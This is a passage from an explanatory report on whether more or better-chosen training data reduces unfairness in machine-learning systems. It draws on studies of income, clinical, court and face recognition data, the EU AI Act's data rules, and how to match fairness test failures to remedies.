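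The floor is the hardest part to estimate, because at practical training-set sizes most of the change comes from the falling term. The forecast also depends on new records coming from the same population as the old ones. To tell whether a high floor comes from bias or noise, the team can fit a curve for a more flexible model with the same inputs. The noise is the same for both models, so a lower floor means the first model was too rigid.

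### What the curves showed on real data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag tested whether more training data reduces unfairness, using a standard dataset of 32,561 people from the US census. Their model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. The gap shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Curves fitted to the results suggested that unlimited data would leave a gap of about four percentage points, compared with six on the full dataset.

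The gap in false positives, people the model wrongly placed above $50,000, was 7.8 points on the full dataset and would be about eight with unlimited data, so more records of the same kind would do almost nothing to reduce it. The model also missed 41.2% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 15.7% of the men. The researchers suggest that the inputs may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's, in which case splitting "manager" into narrower occupations could help more than adding more managers to the data.

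Their second dataset contained the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, which they used to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients. A group's share of the data therefore doesn't reliably indicate how accurate the model is for that group. Averages also hid large differences between ethnic groups with the same illness. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across these groups, so a hospital would learn more from additional data on cancer patients than from a larger sample of all patients.

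The most encouraging result came from predicting book ratings from the text of reviews. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented sex might remove this gap entirely, though this was not measured. An error in predicting a book rating also does far less harm than a refused loan.

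### Face recognition

Broader training data seems to have worked best in face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and found much higher error rates for women with darker skin. The companies soon released new versions with far lower error rates for people with darker skin. According to *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023), the companies attributed the improvement to new training data, which they had collected with skin tone, gender and age in mind.

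A company may change much more than the training data when it releases a new version, so these results cannot isolate the effect of coverage. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They began with images of people from one racial group, added people from a chosen group in batches, and retrained the model from scratch after each batch. For example, they might start with 200 African American people and add 50 East Asian people at a time. They repeated this with three datasets and three types of model.

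The performance measure was AUC, here the chance that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people. Adding people from any group to the training data improved the results for every group. Adding people from the group with the worst results helped that group most and narrowed the gaps between groups, while adding people from the group with the best results widened them.

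Sometimes the group with the worst results was not the one missing from the data. In the largest of the three datasets, adding people labelled African or Caucasian improved results for Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian people did, possibly because the images differed in quality or in how closely they resembled the test photographs. A team should therefore measure which group has the worst results before deciding whom to recruit. The experiment used at most 5,000 people per group, and commercial systems may train on billions of images, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller for them.

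Official tests show that large gaps can persist in current systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. Its tests now compare false matches across 50 combinations of sex, age group and region of birth. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remained in the September 2026 results, even as the leading algorithms changed.

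NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page explains why more training images can solve only part of the problem. False matches, in which face recognition software mistakes two people for the same person, occur even with excellent photos, and one possible cause is that some groups are underrepresented in the training images. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can hide the features of someone with dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better lighting and an adjustable camera would address those causes.

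The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search for faces in the Police National Database. According to Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people (about 100 times as high) and 5.5% for Black people (about 140 times as high). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. False matches can lead to wrongful arrests, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States linked to face misidentification by March 2026.

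The size of the gap depends partly on how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the laboratory found the large differences at a lower accuracy setting. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the laboratory's earlier test of the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police found no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at a match threshold of 0.6 or above. A stricter threshold can reduce false matches without new training data, but the software will miss more true ones. When false matches are very rare, a test needs many more searches to detect a difference between groups.

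The Home Office told Eastern Eye that it had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" in independent tests. This suggests that much smaller gaps are achievable, but because the algorithm itself changed, it is unclear how much of any improvement came from better coverage in the training data.

### Choosing which records to add

A large pool of extra data may have the same gaps as the original. Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, give an example of a model that predicted high incomes less often for women than for men, with a difference of nearly 17%. The pool of additional records contained too few women, especially high-earning ones, and adding all of it left the disparity unchanged. Choosing records to balance the two groups reduced the disparity by 65%, but accuracy fell by 6%.

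The program DataSift looks for additional training records that reduce the disparity without lowering the model's accuracy. It divides the pool of available records into clusters, picks a promising one and estimates which of its records would help most. It then retrains the model with a small batch of them. If the result is better, it keeps the batch and becomes more likely to return to that cluster. It also occasionally tries clusters it has rarely used, in case they contain useful records. In tests on several datasets, the program removed most of the unfairness by adding as little as 4% more data, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.6%.

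In the income example, fairness meant equal selection rates. Records chosen to equalize those rates may not resemble the people the system will make decisions about, so a team that uses such a program should check each group's error rates on an ordinary sample that the program did not help choose.

### Why no dataset covers everyone

Even careful data collection cannot cover every combination of characteristics. Suppose one applicant in 20 speaks little English, one in 50 uses a wheelchair and one in 20 is a lone parent. If these characteristics are independent, one applicant in 20,000 has all three, and a dataset of 100,000 applicants contains about five of them. An organisation sampling at random would need about 20 million records to find 1,000 such applicants.

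Recruiting through disability groups or advice centres would find these applicants faster, but there are too many combinations of characteristics to recruit for each one. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,048,576 combinations. Even if each of the 100,000 people had a different combination, more than 90% of combinations would be missing.

Developers also have to know what data is missing. Holstein and colleagues interviewed a member of a team whose software misidentified major celebrities from some countries. Nobody on the team knew what a missing Taiwanese celebrity looked like, so they could not choose the right photographs to add.

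A model doesn't need examples of every combination of characteristics if it can learn from people who share some of them. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's records. In the face recognition experiment, images from one group also improved results for the others.

Learning about each group separately is not enough when a combination has an effect of its own. For instance, a wheelchair user may depend on a transport service that takes bookings only by phone and only in English. Wheelchair users who speak English can book it, and people who speak little English but don't use a wheelchair can take an ordinary bus. Only someone in both groups misses appointments, and the model will not predict this. It is uncertain how often such effects matter in real decisions. Chen,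 Johansson and Sontag leave combined characteristics to future research, and the datasets that Hong and colleagues used place each person in a single racial group.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic data appears to offer a way round the shortage. Software learns the patterns in real records and generates as many artificial ones as developers want, including records of people with rare combinations of characteristics.

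The artificial records contain no new evidence about what happens to real people. Suppose one of the five people with the rare combination failed to repay a loan. The default rate in the sample is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. A generator could produce 1,000 similar records with a default rate of 20%, which would make the 20% estimate look precise even though the bank still had information about only five real people.

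Synthetic records are more useful when the developers already know the right answer. The council's heating-grant rules count time in a refuge as residence, so the council can invent 1,000 applicants who have stayed in one and label them all correctly. Developers can also darken real photographs to train a face recognition model for poor lighting, because this does not change who is in the picture. In both cases the extra information comes from the developers' knowledge of the right answer, which a bank predicting repayment does not have.

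### The privacy objection

Collecting real data can harm the people it describes. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that the groups researchers want more data about are often the ones the authorities already watch most closely. Their American examples include Black activists, Muslims since the attacks of September 2001, and transgender people. Collecting more data only about such groups makes them bear the burden of correcting a system that already serves others well.

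Answering the same question can also be riskier for some people than for others. Cooper and Abrams point out that a transgender person may face discrimination after disclosing their gender identity, while most other people risk nothing by disclosing theirs.

The objection applies most strongly to collecting additional facts about each person, which is the remedy for noise. Asking 5,000 more people to complete an existing form intrudes less on each of them than asking the current applicants about their savings, health and family. It also matters who holds the data, since a patient may gladly let a hospital use a scan to improve diagnosis, while a benefit claimant can hardly refuse a fraud investigator. However, collecting nothing leaves the group with a less accurate system. Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers ask how much surveillance is tolerable for a given gain in fairness, and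 whether a few well-chosen facts would be enough. A learning curve can help answer this by giving a rough estimate of a group's gain before anyone asks its members for more data.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law sets standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, lending and public benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires datasets to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and accurate as the developer can reasonably make them. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting where it will be used. A developer may combine datasets to meet these standards.

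Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume the data measures, look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when arrests determine where police patrol next. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. But Article 10 sets no minimum number of records for any group and no maximum difference in error rates between groups.

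The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive information, such as ethnic origin and health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must restrict access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The previous rule covered only developers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems and the developers and users of other AI systems. It does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

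Article 4a already applies, but the same regulation postponed Article 10. Its duties begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

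## When more training data does not help or makes things worse

Extra training data can narrow a gap between groups, depending on what the data contains. An organisation can collect more records like those it already has, more records of an underrepresented group, or records from other places and times. Any of these can help, but researchers have found cases where each made no difference or did harm.

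### More records with the same wrong labels

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on managers' ratings. Among women with a certain set of qualifications, half do the job well, but managers rate only 40% of them as successful. If the data contains 100 such women, the share with a good rating will usually fall between 30% and 50%, so the model's estimate might be nearly right by luck. If it contains 10,000, the share will usually fall between 39% and 41%. The larger dataset reduces the random variation in the estimate but leaves it about 10 percentage points too low. If the employer interviews only applicants whose predicted chance of success is at least 45%, the larger dataset makes it almost certain that none of these women will get an interview.

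Measuring instruments can also produce wrong labels. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites research in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, missed low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on a million of these readings would reproduce the error more faithfully than one trained on a thousand. The paper also points out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it is a mismatch between the recorded label and what the developers want to know. They need outside evidence to find it, in this case a more direct blood test.

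More data may do little to narrow even the gaps that a tester measures against the recorded labels. For *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) collected about 1.5 million criminal cases that Wisconsin courts decided between 2000 and 2018. They trained models to predict whether a convicted person would commit another offence within two years, using the person's sex, age, type of offence and number of earlier offences. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 500,000 cases, and the researchers averaged the results over 300 random samples.

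The size of the training set did not affect accuracy or fairness for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the smallest training set produced the largest gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but the smallest gaps in the share of reoffenders missed and the share of people rated high risk. Most of these differences were below one percentage point.

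The simple model had so few inputs that it probably had little left to learn after 1,000 cases, and a model with hundreds of inputs might gain more from extra data. Among defendants who did not reoffend, XGBoost trained on most of the data still wrongly rated 21.6% of white, 24.5% of Black and 32.7% of Native American defendants as high risk. These rates are based on recorded offences, so they cannot show whether the records are biased.

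### Collecting data for the wrong group

In active learning, software chooses which records to label next. It might pick the records the model is least sure about, or those of people from whichever group currently has the worse results. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky tested five ways of choosing records, three of them meant to reduce unfairness, on data that had both a biased label and a better one. The software used only the biased labels, and the researchers checked the results against both.

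One test used a census dataset that records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. The researchers supposed that the developers wanted to predict something else, such as the income a person's skills deserve, and that women were as likely as men to qualify. To simulate this, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until the same share of women and men were labeled "yes", and treated the altered labels as the truth.

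The software started with training data from ten people and added others one at a time. With a method called fair active learning, the model appeared more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the model was less accurate for women when judged by the simulated truth, and that gap widened.

For example, a model that answered "no" for every woman would match 90% of women's recorded labels but only about 67% of their true ones. Judged by the recorded labels, the model would seem to serve men worse, so software that collects more data on the worse-served group would collect more data on men.

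The second test used 1,471 tweets that had each been checked for offensive language by about ten people. As the biased label, the researchers used the answer from whichever checker had shown the most bias against African American English. They treated earlier labels, from people given more careful instructions, as the truth. Again the gap appeared to shrink when it had actually grown. On both datasets, the method that looked fairest when measured with the biased labels was the least fair when measured with the better ones.

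The researchers deliberately made these tests extreme by inventing the correct answers in one and choosing the most biased checkers in the other. The tests show that the reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

### What happens when a group is missing

Ceccon and colleagues compared underrepresentation and label bias by deliberately introducing each into seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images. They analysed the income data twice, once by sex and once by marital status, which made eight comparisons.

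To create underrepresentation, the researchers deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. To create label bias, they kept the records but changed a share of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for example from "good credit risk" to "bad". They left the test data unchanged, so it kept all the group's records and original labels. They trained each model ten times.

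The table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points. For the income data, the true positive rate is the share of high earners the model identified. The results for tabular data are from logistic regression.

| Dataset and groups compared | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | 80% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
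| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Credit, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin photographs, by skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

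Removing 80% of the women from the income data barely changed the gap, partly because the dataset is large and the remaining fifth still included well over a thousand women. The model could also learn from men's records that education and long hours go with higher pay. Flipping the labels of 20% of the high-earning women did as much harm as removing every woman.

Removing unmarried people from the income data narrowed the gap. The model then identified 37% of the high earners among them, up from 29%. Only 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained without unmarried people probably applied the married pattern to them and gave them higher scores.

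Flipped labels did more harm when other inputs were strong proxies for group membership. In the income, local crime and chest X-ray data, a second model could identify a person's group from the other inputs with an AUC above 0.93, so a model trained on biased labels could learn to mark down that group in particular. This was much harder in the COMPAS and employment data, where the AUC was below 0.70. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the inputs most closely tied to group membership, flipped labels did less harm.

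A model can have a small gap between groups and still be useless. After every favourable label for Black defendants in the COMPAS data was flipped, the gap between Black and white defendants was 15 points, slightly smaller than at the start. But the model had become much worse for both groups. It correctly identified only 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and only 22% of the white ones, down from 85%.

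These results suggest that label bias can do more harm than a shortage of records, but nobody knows whether flipping 20% of labels is as common in practice as losing 80% of a group's records. The test labels were also unbiased only in the sense that the researchers had not altered them. The COMPAS labels, for example, still reflected whom the police had arrested.

Balancing the numbers of Black and white defendants in the training data did not ensure fairness in Wisconsin either. Li, Goel and Ash deleted records to create five training sets with different racial mixes. The least fair models came from the set with equal numbers of Black and white people both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. The researchers could not explain this result.

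### Is it ever better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues argue that if 20% of a group's favourable labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data altogether. In six of the eight comparisons, the average gap was smaller when they left the group out than when they included it with flipped labels.

Most of those differences were too small and too variable to support the claim. Leaving women out of the income data, for instance, reduced the gap by one percentage point, with a standard deviation of eight. Only the comparison by marital status had a difference larger than its standard deviation, at 13 points with a standard deviation of six. But leaving out unmarried people had also narrowed the gap when the labels were correct, so biased labels cannot be the whole explanation.

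A standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and an average of ten runs is more reliable. Even so, a rough test on the averages gives only one clear result in favour of leaving a group out, again for marital status. It also gives one clear result against, for the chest X-rays, where leaving women out widened the gap by three points. This evidence doesn't justify omitting a group as a general policy. Correcting the labels would address the cause, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

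### Why face recognition may be different

None of the seven datasets involved face recognition, where broader coverage has narrowed gaps between groups. In a table, someone has already described each person with useful facts, such as years of education, that mean much the same for women and men. A face recognition model has to learn from images which details distinguish people. If its training data includes few faces from a group, it may never learn the details that best distinguish people in that group.

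The two sets of medical images give some support to this explanation. Removing all the women from the chest X-ray data raised the gap from one point to six, a statistically significant increase. For skin photographs, the gap in true positive rates did not grow significantly. But removing just a fifth of the images of darker skin moved the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) from one point in favour of darker skin to three points against it.

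The experiment also removed records but never added any. Darker skin appeared in 14% of the original skin photographs, so the results cannot show what would happen if that share rose to 50%.

### Three measures for diagnosing a dataset

Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that a team can calculate from its own data before it collects more.

The first, the representation difference, is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. A dataset with 70% men and 30% women has a difference of 0.4. The team has to compare this figure with the same difference among the people the system will make decisions about.

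The AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other inputs measures how well those inputs act as proxies for the group. Isley and colleagues ran the same test on admissions applications.

The measure of label bias, called the separation difference, is less familiar. It uses pairs of people, one with a favourable label and one without, and asks how often the model gives the higher score to the person with the favourable label. Suppose a lender's model gets these results:

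| Person who repaid | Person who did not | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 85% |
| Woman | Woman | 75% |
| Man | Woman | 90% |
| Woman | Man | 70% |

The difference within groups is 85 − 75 = 10 points, and the difference across groups is 90 − 70 = 20 points. The separation difference is their average, 15 points or 0.15. If the lender wrongly recorded some women as not having repaid, those women would still resemble reliable borrowers, so the model would rank more of the women's pairs incorrectly and the separation difference would rise.

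When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly steady. In the COMPAS data, however, flipping labels hardly changed the separation difference. This failure is awkward because COMPAS is one of the best-known cases of suspected label bias.

A high separation difference can also occur when the labels are sound. The application form may contain less useful information about women, or the groups may really have different repayment rates. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data that reflects real differences, and they set no thresholds for any of the measures. A high value is a good reason to check a sample of labels by hand, though labels can also be wrong when the value is low.

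### Borrowing data from other hospitals

A hospital with too few patients to train a model often borrows records from other hospitals, which introduces distribution shift. Suppose 2% of intensive-care patients die at one hospital and 10% at another. If the first hospital trains a model on equal numbers of patients from both, 6% of the patients in its training data will have died. The model will tend to overestimate the risk at the first hospital unless its inputs explain why the death rates differ.

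Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off between the amount of data and how well it matches the patients. In a simplified version, if n₁ of the n training records are the hospital's own, then

mismatch = (n₁ ÷ n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁ ÷ n) × d₂

Here d₁ measures how much the hospital's own records differ from the patients it will treat, and d₂ does the same for the borrowed records. Suppose d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 5. Adding 1,000 borrowed records to 1,000 of the hospital's own raises the mismatch from 1 to 3, and adding 9,000 raises it to 4.6. A larger dataset also reduces chance errors, so borrowing helps only when that reduction outweighs the added mismatch.

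The researchers tested this by predicting deaths at 12 American hospitals. Combining records from two hospitals improved the predictions in most cases, but the size of the effect varied widely. For example, adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

The effects on fairness were harder to predict. When hospital 443 added training data from the three hospitals with the most similar records, accuracy for its worst-served group rose from 58% to 83%, and the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 33 points to 5. When hospital 199 did the same, accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, and the gap grew from 20 points to 45. Its overall AUC still improved from 0.842 to 0.855, so someone who checked only overall performance would have approved the change.

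Shen and colleagues think small samples probably contributed to the result at hospital 199. Its patients were 96% white and about 2% Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients. Changing one prediction would move the accuracy for Black patients by 14 points.

### Choosing which hospital to borrow from

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked for a rule for choosing which records a hospital should add. They used data from the same 12 hospitals and from emergency, elective and urgent admissions at a Boston hospital. In the main experiment, they started with 1,000 of a hospital's own records and added 1,000 from another. In a second experiment, they added only records from one racial group.

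None of three plausible rules for choosing which hospital's records to add reliably predicted an improvement in accuracy for a particular group. The rules were to choose the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group have the most similar records. At hospital 458, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but records from nearly all of them reduced accuracy for patients recorded as "other".

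Some of the reported changes involve very few people. In Boston, adding emergency records to urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points. But the urgent data contained only 17 Black patients, so the drop was equivalent to less than one patient on average.

The best predictor was what the researchers call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group the model predicts will die and the share who actually die. If a model predicts 12 deaths among 100 patients and only 4 die, at least 8 predictions must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 92%. In general,

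accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Accuracy for minority groups tended to rise when an added source reduced this discrepancy. But a low discrepancy does not guarantee good predictions, because a model can predict the right number of deaths but for the wrong patients. To calculate the discrepancy, a hospital also has to train a model with each source and know the real outcomes, and by then it could measure accuracy directly.

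Tan, Shen and Chen also tested recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match actual death rates. They conclude that adding data worked best when combined with recalibration. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of hospital to borrow data from.

| Group | Choice of hospital | Data only | Data and recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
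| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The combination clearly worked best only for white patients. For Black patients, recalibration slightly reduced the benefit of the best choice, and for both minority groups it made the worst choice more harmful. This may be because the researchers recalibrated each model on only 200 records, which at most of the hospitals would have included few minority patients.

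A hospital can identify the best choice only after seeing the test results. If it has to choose in advance, it should expect a gain closer to the median, which for Black patients was 0.6 points from data alone, with an uncertainty of 2.6.

### Old records

An organisation's own old records can also come from a different population. Li, Goel and Ash trained models on two years of Wisconsin cases at a time and tested them on later ones. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants was about 8 points for models trained on the oldest cases and less than 2 points for those trained on the newest. Overall AUC hardly changed. When the researchers tested all the models on the same cases, those trained on older data were still much less fair.

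Part of the cause may be poor record-keeping. The researchers counted each person's prior offences by searching the court database, which is incomplete for earlier decades. The average count was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000, probably because the later defendants' histories were more complete. A count of zero in 2000 could therefore easily describe someone with several convictions missing from the database. If a court added the old cases to its training data, it would have more records, but one of the most important inputs would not mean the same thing in all of them.

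### What the No-Free-Fairness theorems prove

The theoretical paper *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, June 2026) argues that some unfairness would remain even with perfect data. Its three theorems differ in what they assume and how much they prove.

The first assumes that even the best possible decision rule makes some errors about a particular group, because people with identical inputs have different outcomes. Call the lowest achievable error rate for this group e, and let r be everyone else's error rate divided by the group's. If r is 1, the error rates are equal, and if r is below 1, the group is worse off. When r is 1 or less, the theorem states that

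overall error ≥ r × e

The proof is short. Let p be the group's share of the population and g its actual error rate, which is at least e. The overall error is p × g + (1 − p) × r × g. Because r is at most 1, this is at least r × g, and therefore at least r × e. (If r is above 1, the limit is (1 − p) × r × e.)

In the bank example, error rates could not fall below 16% for group B and 10% for group A, however many records the bank collected. If no rule using the bank's inputs can do better, and group B makes up a fifth of applicants, the lowest possible overall error rate is 11.2%. To equalize the two groups' error rates, the bank would have to make its decisions about group A worse, raising the overall error rate to at least 16%.

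That limit applies only while the inputs stay the same, so asking about savings might lower it. If both groups had a minimum error of 10%, the bank could reach the lowest possible error and perfect equality at the same time, so the theorem doesn't show that fairness always increases error.

The second theorem assumes that every label is correct and a perfect rule exists, but the developers have a limited number of training records. The proof uses a population in which everyone outside the chosen group belongs to a type, and there are at least twice as many types as training records. A coin toss decides the correct answer for each type. The training data can cover at most half of the types, and the model can do no better than chance on the rest, so it gets at least a quarter of the people outside the chosen group wrong on average.

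Than concludes that good data alone cannot guarantee fairness, but the theorem does not rule out equal error rates. It shows that in the worst case the error-rate ratio r averages at least 1/4, and equal error rates normally give an r of 1. The exception is when the group's error rate is very low, because the calculation replaces it with a fixed minimum to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The worst-case population also changes with the size of the dataset. For 1,000 records, the proof requires a population with at least 2,000 types. Developers who collected 20,000 records from that population would probably see nearly all of the types, unless the chosen group made up almost everyone. A proof that the error stays high with 20,000 records would require a different population, with at least 40,000 types.

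Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. But the same proof implies that, in the worst case, no amount of data can reduce the overall error below a quarter of the share of people outside the group, with or without a fairness requirement. The exponential figure is therefore poor evidence of how much more data fairness requires.

The third theorem gives the same result as the first for a type of model that cannot fit a group's pattern. Chen, Johansson and Sontag call this source of error "bias". Than still lists better coverage as a possible remedy, along with richer inputs and more flexible models.

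### Why better coverage worked in other cases

Some results seem to contradict each other because the experiments started with different amounts of data. On the income data, Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing 80% of the women from the same data made little difference. But the first experiment started with only about 320 women, while the second still had well over a thousand after the cut. Both results are consistent with a model that improves quickly with the first few hundred women and slowly after that.

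Labels are another reason that adding data works better for face recognition than for the health-care program that predicted cost. Face recognition developers usually know whether two photographs show the same person, so they can label additional images correctly. In the health-care program, every additional record had the same flawed label.

The source of the added records also matters. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding data reduced gaps between groups when it also improved the groups' representation. That work mostly assumed that the new records came from the same population as the old ones. A hospital that borrows records from another city or a court that uses cases from 20 years ago cannot assume this.

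A team can investigate these problems before paying for a large dataset. Checking 200 labels per group against better evidence costs far less than collecting 20,000 new records, and it may show that the new records would only repeat errors in the existing labels. If the labels are accurate, a learning curve can show whether more records from a group are likely to help. If the new records would come from another source, the team can try a small batch first and measure its effect on each group that has enough test cases.

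Ceccon and colleagues recommend using well-checked records of a group for testing instead of training when such records are scarce. Suppose a bank already has 5,000 training records of self-employed women and obtains 500 more with carefully verified outcomes. Adding these to the training data would probably change the model very little. If the bank used them as a test set instead, it could measure an error rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points. The choice is harder for a bank with only 40 such women in its training data, because the new records may be as useful for training as for testing.

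## Choosing a remedy after a failed test

A failed test shows that a system treats a group worse, but seldom shows why. Biased labels, too few records and a badly placed cut-off can all produce the same gap, and fixing one may not fix the others. The team therefore needs to confirm that the gap is real, find its cause, choose a remedy that addresses it, and test again on new cases.

### From the failure to its source

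Repeating the test on new cases shows whether the gap was just due to chance in the sample or the system's output. Ul Haq and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna's shortlists changed from run to run even when the CVs stayed the same, so a single shortlist that drops a woman is very weak evidence of bias. If the possible harm is serious, staff should decide the cases while the team repeats the test.

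The team should then find where the gap is concentrated. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, argues that a single fairness number cannot show this, and that auditors should identify where in the data a system discriminates. A gap of 4 percentage points for disabled applicants might come entirely from the one in ten who spent time in hospital, for whom the gap is 40 points. Repairing the rule about hospital stays would then be safer than retraining the whole model.

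The table matches common test results to a likely source and a first remedy. It starts with labels because error rates are unreliable if the labels are wrong.

| What the team finds | Likely source | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| A check of past records finds more wrong labels for one group | Label bias | A better label |
| Changing only the name changes decisions | The model reacts to signs of group membership | Remove those signs, or change the model |
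| Paired tests pass, but selection rates differ | A proxy, or a real difference | Check whether the input is relevant, then drop or replace it |
| One group's error rate is high and still falling as data grows | Too few records | More records from that group |
| One group's error rate is high and no longer falling | Inputs that say too little about the group, or too rigid a model | New inputs, a more flexible model, or human decisions |
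| Scores are consistently too high or too low for one group | Poor calibration | Recalibration |
| Reviewers correct fewer mistakes for one group | The review process | More time, better information or different reviewers |

### Better labels, fewer proxies and recalibration

Switching to a better label addresses the cause of label bias, as it did in the health-care program that predicted cost. It requires that someone has recorded the right outcome or can still find it out. The main risk is that the new label is also biased. Diagnoses miss people whom nobody examined, even though they look like a better measure of illness than spending. Ionescu and colleagues describe models of postpartum depression that rated white mothers at higher risk than mothers from ethnic minorities, even after developers tried to remove bias. The likely reason is that doctors screen and treat minority mothers less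 often.

Developers who remove a proxy assume that it reveals more about group membership than about the outcome. They risk losing useful information while the remaining inputs still reveal the group. Tan and colleagues measured this by deleting lines from their nameless CVs one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash could no longer reliably identify gender once hobbies, volunteering and activities were gone, but the line on languages still revealed ethnicity. An employer who wanted to hide both would have to delete all four lines, including languages that some jobs require.

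Recalibration adjusts a group's scores to match its actual outcomes. For example, if only 20% of the group's members who score 30% turn out to have wrong claims, their score becomes 20%. This requires accurate labels and enough recent cases from the group. In the intensive-care experiment, recalibrating on just 200 records sometimes made predictions for minority patients worse. Recalibration also keeps a group's members in the same order, so it cannot fix a model that picks out the wrong members.

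### Reweighting, with numbers

Reweighting changes how much each past record counts in training but not its label. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias repairs, notes that reweighting is useful only with a model that can take the weights into account.

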